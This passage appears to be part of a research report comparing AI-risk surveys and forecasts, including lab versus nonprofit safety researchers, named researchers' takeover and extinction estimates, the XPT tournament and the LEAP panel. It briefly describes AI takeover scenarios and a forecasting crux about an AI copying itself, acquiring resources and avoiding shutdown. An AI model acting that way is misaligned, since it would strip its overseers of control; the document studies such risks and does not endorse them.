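| Named hype as a main worry | 7% | 4% |
| Named jobs as a main worry | 9% | 7% |
| Named the environment as a main worry | 0% | 2% |
| AI companies should train only on material whose creators have given permission | 43% | 47% |

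The first and third differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the gap on training data as not significant and give no significance level for the gap on jobs. The jobs gap may be due to chance, because comparing two groups on about 50 categories of worry would produce two or three significant differences by luck at the usual threshold.

Company researchers were also more likely than others to say that the public is too worried about AI's risks. Of the UCL results, this comes closest to showing that industry is less concerned about risk in general. But it is weak evidence about their views on catastrophe, because respondents were judging the public's worries and could interpret "risks" as they liked. A company researcher might think people worry too much about chatbots giving wrong answers and too little about engineered pandemics. About equal shares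 in each sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

Industry respondents' greater worry about hype might reflect more doubt about powerful AI, since 10% of people who doubted that AGI is inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who thought it inevitable. But people who sell AI products or build them to a deadline also see exaggerated claims firsthand, and could object to them whatever they expect of AI in the long run.

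In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, nearly all researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and industry and academia did not differ significantly in their concern about those effects. Two-thirds of the whole sample thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. The Delphi experts similarly assigned most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. It would be interesting to know whether lab employees on that panel agreed, since they were in effect rating their own employers, but this would reveal their views on accountability, not on how likely a disaster is.

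The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,013 expert respondents and also focused on these broader attitudes. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on different parts of society, and who should govern AI. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Experts at companies and universities could answer such questions differently because they disagree about benefits or about whom to trust, and still give the same odds of extinction.

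Researchers' optimism about AI's benefits is an especially poor guide to how much risk they see. In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% thought the risks greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). A researcher who expects AI to cure many diseases could choose the first answer and still fear a catastrophe. Many researchers do seem both hopeful and worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 21% were simply positive.

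## How do safety researchers at labs compare with those at nonprofits?

Safety researchers do much the same work at labs and nonprofits, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the employer than comparing industry with academia does. But only one survey, from May 2021, seems to have published safety researchers' risk estimates by employer, and just six respondents said they worked at OpenAI. Their estimates were lower on average than those from other organisations, but more than half of the difference came from unusually high estimates at one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

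### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a short survey to about 117 people who researched the long-term risks of AI, and 44 answered. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to some people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to relevant staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work. Anthropic, founded the same year as the survey, was not one of these organisations. Because FHI and CHAI were university centres, the survey compares lab staff with everyone else, rather than with nonprofit staff alone.

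Both questions asked how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been", but they gave different causes. In one, which I will call the safety-research question, the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research.

For one question, respondents had to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge effort, such as having ten thousand good researchers work on safety for 200 years before anyone built AGI. In the other question, on misalignment, the cause was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

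Bensinger published the anonymised answers, so it is possible to work out the figures for each employer.

| Employer | People | Safety research: mean | Safety research: median | Misalignment: mean | Misalignment: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 17.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
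| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Not declared | 17 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| **Everyone** | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

One person who declared no employer gave ranges (10–50% and 10–90%) instead of single numbers, so the averages cover 43 people. When Bensinger discussed the misalignment question with readers, he gave means and medians for OpenAI, for MIRI, and for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. His figures all match the individual answers.

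No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so OpenAI is the only lab with results. DeepMind's safety researchers may have ignored the survey or left the employer question blank. It is unclear what share of OpenAI's safety researchers the six OpenAI respondents represent. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI, posted the survey in an 85-member Slack channel and asked people to reply only if they did relevant work.

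### How much of the gap comes from MIRI?

The five MIRI staff gave answers between 66% and 98% to the misalignment question. The highest answer from anyone who named a different employer was 63%. Chance is a very poor explanation for this gap, even with so few people. If employer made no difference, the MIRI staff would give the five highest answers among the 27 people who named an employer only about once in 80,000 tries.

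In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger invited readers to guess the survey's results. One reader noted afterwards that they had correctly predicted much higher estimates from MIRI staff than from other people, though their guesses for the survey as a whole were too low.

MIRI has long argued that advanced AI would probably be disastrous unless researchers solve some very hard problems first. People who find this convincing are more likely to want to work there, and working there presumably exposes them to more arguments for it. The high answers therefore reflect one organisation's outlook, and there is no reason to expect them from nonprofits in general.

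MIRI's five respondents have a large effect on the overall mean for the misalignment question. The mean of all 43 answers is 40.1%, while the mean of MIRI's five is 80%. Without them, the overall mean falls to 34.8%. The 16 people who gave a number but no employer have a mean of 44.6%, and excluding them as well leaves 22 people with a mean of 27.8%.

Removing only the undeclared respondents would lower the mean to 37.4%, a smaller change than removing only the MIRI respondents, even though there are three times as many undeclared respondents. Some of the undeclared respondents may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger invited 17 MIRI staff, and if they responded at the same rate as everyone else, six or seven answered, which would put one or two in the undeclared group. The median is less sensitive to these removals, staying at 30% without the MIRI respondents and falling to 26% without either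 group.

### What remains of the gap between OpenAI and the others

Among people who named an employer, OpenAI staff can be compared with everyone else, either with or without MIRI.

| Misalignment question | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% |
| FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy | 16 | 30% | 25% |
| The same three and MIRI | 21 | 42% | 50% |

The other organisations' mean and median estimates are about twice OpenAI's when MIRI is included. Without MIRI, OpenAI's mean is still 10 percentage points lower, but its median is one point higher. On the safety-research question, OpenAI and the three organisations other than MIRI have the same median, 12.5%, although OpenAI's mean is lower (13% compared with 21%).

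A 10-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors here, so chance could easily produce it. The nearly equal medians are not strong evidence of agreement either. Of the 16 people at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, eight answered 15% or less and eight answered 35% or more, which puts their median at 25%. If one of the low answers had been 40%, the median would have been 37.5%.

The six OpenAI answers are closer together. Two were 10% or lower and four were between 22% and 30%. At the other three organisations, half the answers were above 30%. If all 22 people were drawn from the same pool, there would be about a one in 25 chance that none of the six at OpenAI answered above 30%. That is suggestive, but less so than it sounds, because the 30% threshold was chosen after looking at the answers.

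The comparison also mixes technical safety researchers with people who work on governance or strategy. Five of the six people at OpenAI said they had done a lot of technical safety work, as did five people at FHI and CHAI. On the misalignment question, the OpenAI five had a mean of 20% and a median of 30%, and the other five had a mean of 37% and a median of 40%. The OpenAI estimates are still lower, but with five people in each group, this difference could easily be chance too.

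In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than 10% on a claim close to the safety-research question. In his later survey, 10 of the 15 technical researchers who named one of these employers answered that question with a probability above 10%. This included all five at MIRI, three of the five at FHI and CHAI combined, and two of the five at OpenAI.

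Respondents who didn't name their employer could change the results for OpenAI. Two of them answered 92% and 95% on the misalignment question. If both worked at OpenAI, its mean would rise from 21% to 39%, though its median would only rise to 30%. Bensinger had also invited people who had recently left OpenAI, and it is unclear what they put as their employer. If the most worried people had left and didn't name an employer, the remaining OpenAI answers would understate how worried its safety researchers had been a year earlier.

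Some comments from OpenAI staff help explain their estimates. The person who gave the lowest answer, 2%, put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94%, so they thought the risk was low despite expecting AGI to be built. Another person gave 15% on the safety-research question and 30% on misalignment. They were much more optimistic about careful safety researchers building the first AGI themselves than about those researchers giving instructions to someone else. Someone with that view has a good reason to work at a lab, whatever they think the overall risk is.

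### A survey without lab staff

Sam Clarke and colleagues surveyed a similar community in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers, some independent and the rest from 12 organisations, including FHI, CHAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 answered. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was among the organisations, so the survey can't be used to compare lab staff with others directly, but it gives a separate estimate for people outside the labs.

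Their mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and their median was 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey accounts for some of the difference between this mean of 23% and Bensinger's 40%. Only one of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. If Clarke and colleagues' 2020 sample had included the same share of MIRI staff as Bensinger's, and each had answered 80%, its mean would have been about 33%. The rest could come from differences in who else was invited or in the questions, since Clarke and colleagues asked about a broader set of causes, including misuse and war.

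OpenAI's safety researchers seem at least as worried as this group. Their mean for misalignment in 2021 (21%) was about the same as the 2020 group's mean for all AI catastrophes (23%), and their median was higher (26% compared with 10%). The 2020 group's question was broader, so it should have produced higher answers if the two groups had held the same views. Clarke and colleagues also asked which kinds of catastrophe were most likely, assuming that AI had caused one. The median respondent gave about half of the probability to three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems gain power or push the future in a direction nobody wanted. Halving the 23% mean suggests that the 2020 group's estimate for misalignment alone may have been closer to 12%, though multiplying a mean by a median is crude.

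In Bensinger's survey, OpenAI staff had a lower mean risk estimate than staff at other organisations excluding MIRI, but they seem to have been more worried than the people Clarke and colleagues surveyed in 2020. The two groups outside the labs may differ partly because the 2020 survey reached more organisations where AI was one subject among several, and partly because the questions were different. A lab's safety team can therefore look more or less worried than nonprofits depending on which nonprofits are in the sample.

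### Safety leaders in 2026

A newer survey covers people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers asked them, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

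The organisers published some results by when people expected AGI but none by employer, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 59 worked at labs or whether they answered differently. Even with a breakdown by employer, only a large gap would have been statistically significant. If ten of the 59 were lab staff, for example, their mean would have needed to differ from everyone else's by about 16 points.

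The question also covered every cause, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. One respondent attributed most of their estimate to the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The summit's guest list also shaped the result. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, which the critic guessed covered about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers agreed that they had selected guests this way. The survey therefore suggests that prominent safety people were still much more worried than typical AI authors, whose median estimate in the December 2024 ESPAI was 10%. It doesn't show whether working at a lab makes a difference.

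Nobody appears to have published safety researchers' risk estimates broken down by employer since 2021, so the results for OpenAI are more than five years old and predate ChatGPT. There are none for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Field's 2025 survey included only about seven safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

### Estimates from named researchers

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has given the clearest recent public estimate from a safety researcher inside a lab. In September 2026, he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He gave the figure while publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives".

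Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a comparable estimate in 2026, putting the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years.

| Person | Employer at the time | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
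| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | About 35% |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |

Shlegeris's 35% is for an AI takeover within ten years, which need not kill everyone, while Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is for extinction within ten years. Multiplying 35% by the estimated 25% chance that a takeover eventually leads to extinction gives about 9%. Hubinger's figure is higher, even though it leaves out extinction that comes after the ten years. On this rough comparison, Hubinger, the lab researcher, is at least as worried as Shlegeris, the nonprofit one. But "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and two people can't represent two groups.

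Estimates from nonprofits also vary widely. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has given a P(doom) above 80%, compared with Christiano's 22% for a takeover, although the two numbers refer to different events. Whether Hubinger looks optimistic or pessimistic beside nonprofit researchers depends largely on which of these estimates is used.

Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" suggests that some colleagues share his concern, but the statement doesn't include their probability estimates. Axios reports that many readers saw his post as a communications blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither interpretation shows he was insincere, but both are reasons to be careful about treating a public statement like an anonymous survey answer.

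Researchers may also give lower numbers in public than they believe because they don't want to sound extreme. After Bensinger published his results, one researcher wrote that he had caught himself giving lower probabilities for the arrival of powerful AI when he expected listeners to find high ones off-putting. Bensinger similarly suggested that someone who calls a risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a crank. But Clarke and colleagues' earlier anonymous survey produced fairly low medians, so anonymity alone doesn't lead safety researchers to give high numbers.

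Some of these people are also hard to assign to one side. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he would have counted as nonprofit staff in 2021. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He wrote at the time that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, but Axios gives no new probability from him. Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and now works at neither. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey thought most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs, and considered this fine but not enough.

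Job moves can shift a group's average risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. A lab's average falls if worried researchers leave in protest, and rises if it recruits worried researchers from nonprofits to work on safety.

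## How far apart are AI risk experts and superforecasters?

In a 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times that of superforecasters. For extinction, it was nearly eight times as high. The groups had months to persuade each other, but neither changed its estimates much.

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they weren't selected for concern about AI. But the tournament's published results don't separate lab insiders from other experts, so they can't show whether insiders differ from either group.

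### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, the XPT, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. (Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the totals for experts and superforecasters the other way round, but the experts in each field add up to 80.)

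There were 59 questions, many covering several dates. Everyone first forecast alone, then joined a team to discuss and revise their answers. Experts and superforecasters worked in separate teams until the organisers brought the two groups together. Each team wrote up its main arguments for higher and lower estimates.

The XPT's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2030. They also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share good arguments, which they would have reason to keep from rivals in an ordinary forecasting contest.

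Prizes for accuracy can't work for forecasts about 2100, because most participants will be dead by then, and if AI has caused extinction, no one will be alive to receive a prize. For years after 2030, the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

### Why reward people for predicting each other?

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error, so an error of four points reduces it much more than an error of two. If a forecaster expects the other group to research a question carefully, her best guess at that group's median is her own careful estimate.

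The paper illustrates this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win money only if all three agree, so they could win with any of these answers. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone does. If they also expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by answering 500 million.

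Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to be scored against actual outcomes, to be scored reciprocally, or to have no incentive for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring works for questions with known outcomes, but no experiment can yet test it on forecasts for 2100.

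The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer is doubtful for AI extinction, since the XPT's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of discussion. Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack. A lab employee who had seen alarming results from an unreleased model would score best by ignoring them when predicting outsiders' forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But a larger team wouldn't help with a lab's secrets, because all 50 people would probably miss them.

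Participants in the XPT gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of experts and superforecasters. Those who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for a global catastrophe was 12% among all 32 AI experts and 3% among the fifth of them who best predicted others' forecasts, though that fifth was only about six people.

These lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts also have good judgement about AI. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate will often guess too high for everyone else and score badly, even if she is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

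Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may have scored higher mostly because they know one another well.

### The estimates for 2100

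The table has the median estimates for AI and, for comparison, for all causes combined.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, while the last two rows include experts from every field. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

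The ratio between the two groups' estimates is larger for extinction, but the difference in percentage points is larger for a global catastrophe (about 10 points, compared with 2.6). Ratios between very small probabilities need some caution, because few people have practice telling 0.4% from 0.1%, and answers can change a lot when a survey asks for odds instead of percentages.

The teams' written summaries give some reasons for the disagreement. People with low estimates argued that AI would struggle to kill all but 5,000 people, since some live in very remote places and would pose no threat to it. They also expected armed forces to resist, and pointed out that AI had often fallen short of predictions. People with higher estimates emphasised rapid recent progress and the possibility of engineered pathogens. They also thought that humans would give AI control of important systems because that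 would be efficient.

AI risk experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a global catastrophe than about whether such a catastrophe would cause extinction. The median probability of extinction was a quarter of the median for a global catastrophe among experts, and a little under a fifth among superforecasters. Both groups therefore seem to have thought that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction, so the difficulty of killing nearly everyone probably doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

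Different expectations about when AGI will arrive might explain some of this gap. One question asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would say that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. AI experts gave 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

A follow-up survey asked tournament participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction during the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. If these figures are comparable, assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the experts' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement isn't about when AGI will arrive.

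However, the follow-up question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI. The new medians of 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, so assuming AGI may have hardly changed people's estimates. The figures may have risen mainly because the question covered more ways to go extinct.

Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%). They may have thought AI risk was underfunded relative to its size.

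### Who were the AI experts?

The organisers looked for experts at universities, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then chose applicants based on their publications and work history. The organisers say the final group included well-published AI researchers from leading company and university labs. Some of the 32 AI experts may therefore have been frontier lab insiders, but the organisers name no employers and give no numbers in this description.

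The experts were probably closer to the AI safety community than to the researchers who answer ESPAI. Across all fields, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which could have made the remaining experts even less typical.

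Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted that the experts knew much about machine learning. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him as writing that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning." McCluskey also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and complained that the tournament spread its discussions over too many questions.

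McCluskey's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the organisers' description, because he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants and could have missed the well-published AI researchers. But if such researchers were rare on his team, "AI expert" may often have meant someone who studied AI's effects or risks and had never trained a large model. The tournament would then be poor evidence of what people who build AI believe.

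Other participants described careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. A few careless answers have little effect on a median, but a lack of serious discussion could help explain why people didn't change their minds. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He guessed that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

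The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 was released, and they mostly kept their views.

### A closer look at the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

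The organisers found the 11 domain experts in the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

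| Question | Concerned group's median | Sceptical group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (start of project) | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (end of project) | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
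| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. These ratios don't measure the typical gap between experts and superforecasters, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The discussions may not have caused the small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

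The first two rows define existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. One reader estimated that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI. Rosenberg replied that the concerned group's advisers had thought it would cover enough of the risk. The question about 60% of people dying partly addresses the objection, and the gap there was still about 30-fold.

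The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds about the risk by 2100. The best crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

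That change was small because sceptics thought such a discovery important but unlikely. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said that sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, but gave it only about a 1% chance of happening.

The two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar probabilities for severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in wellbeing. They differed most on how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this within a few decades, while the sceptics thought it would take centuries.

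The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments and pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

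Some sceptics considered even their own low estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Differences in probability estimates can therefore exaggerate people's disagreement about how much governments and companies should do.

Karger sees the project as evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI risk because they haven't engaged with each other's arguments. Participants could summarise the other side's views well. He also sees no reason to think that spending 1,000 hours instead of 50 or 100 would have led them to agree.

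Another objection came from a participant, who argued in the comments on the project that the organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so failing to persuade them is weak evidence of how convincing other superforecasters would find the arguments. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group replied that the sceptics could still have raised their estimates by a few points if the discussion had exposed flaws in their reasoning. The fact that they didn't is some evidence of how other superforecasters would respond, but it would be stronger if the sceptics had been a random sample.

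### How accurate have the forecasts been?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

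Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities the groups assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
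| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave these results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, so AI progress surprised them less. All four results reflect AI improving faster than most people expected, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate pieces of evidence that experts forecast better. The expert figures may also come from few people, since only five to nine experts answered the questions about when AGI or similarly advanced AI would arrive.

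Experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were about 30 times the true figure for superforecasters and 60 times for experts.

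Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. People who work on a technology, including frontier lab staff, may tend to expect more from it because of inside knowledge or self-selection.

Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects little change would also do well on such questions but would be wrong about a sudden catastrophe.

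The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to trust a group's median more than one expert's estimate. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI progress.

### What does accuracy up to 2025 say about 2100?

Participants who forecast the 38 questions well were about as worried about the long run as those who forecast them badly. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of different risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With around 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, so these results rule out a strong relationship between measured accuracy and risk estimates. A weaker one could exist, especially since 38 questions measure forecasting skill only roughly.

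This finding also weakens the case for trusting the lower risk estimates given by people with high reciprocal scores. There is some evidence that these people forecast short-term questions better, but that is not a reason to believe their estimates of long-term risk if good short-term forecasters don't generally give lower ones.

Accuracy on the AI questions would be more relevant than accuracy across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons. But a forecast of extinction depends on several judgements, such as how capable AI will become, what goals it will have and whether people could stop it. The results so far concern only how capable AI will become. Two people could correctly predict that an AI would win a gold medal in mathematics and still disagree about whether a more powerful one would cause human extinction.

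They do give some reason to discount low estimates that depend on slow AI progress. Superforecasters who thought recent advances were hype should probably raise their estimates. Those who already expected powerful AI this century, but gave low estimates because they thought society would control it, have less reason to change their minds.

Reaching 2100 without AI causing human extinction would do little to settle the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 3% gives that outcome a 97% probability, and someone who puts it at 0.38% gives it 99.62%, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. For a global catastrophe, where the estimates are 12% and 2.13%, avoiding one would favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.11.

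More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will, and AI experts gave 9%. The answer will be better evidence of how fast AI is advancing than of how dangerous it is. It will also be weak evidence of what experts think today, and the institute's newer panel, LEAP, is a better source for that.

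## What do forecasting panels with AI company staff show?

Two recent forecasting studies include AI company staff. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked about global catastrophe, but its headline results combine company staff with academics and policy researchers. LEAP also compared company staff with academics on how fast AI will advance, and their forecasts were much the same. The other study asked about AI's effects on the US economy.

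Both studies also included conditional forecasts, in which people assumed that AI progress would be slow or rapid. People may give different risk estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how dangerous a given rate of progress would be, and conditional forecasts help to separate these two reasons.

### Who is on the LEAP panel?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, launched LEAP in June 2025 as a monthly survey planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys and the two groups the institute compares them with.

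| Group | People | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Many work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments |
| US public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier research |

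The organisers categorised people by their current employer, so a researcher who now works at a frontier lab counts as industry, even if the organisers found them through a well-cited university paper.

Only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five companies in the table, one of which, Nvidia, is best known for making chips. Another 21 worked for other large AI developers or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading language models, so a few may also be lab insiders. The remaining 35 joined through their publications, referrals or other routes.

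Many of the industry staff are researchers. Murphy and colleagues found citation counts for 59% of them, and the median was 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. The two groups are therefore more alike than one would expect from their labels, and LEAP may be of little use for learning about company staff who don't publish.

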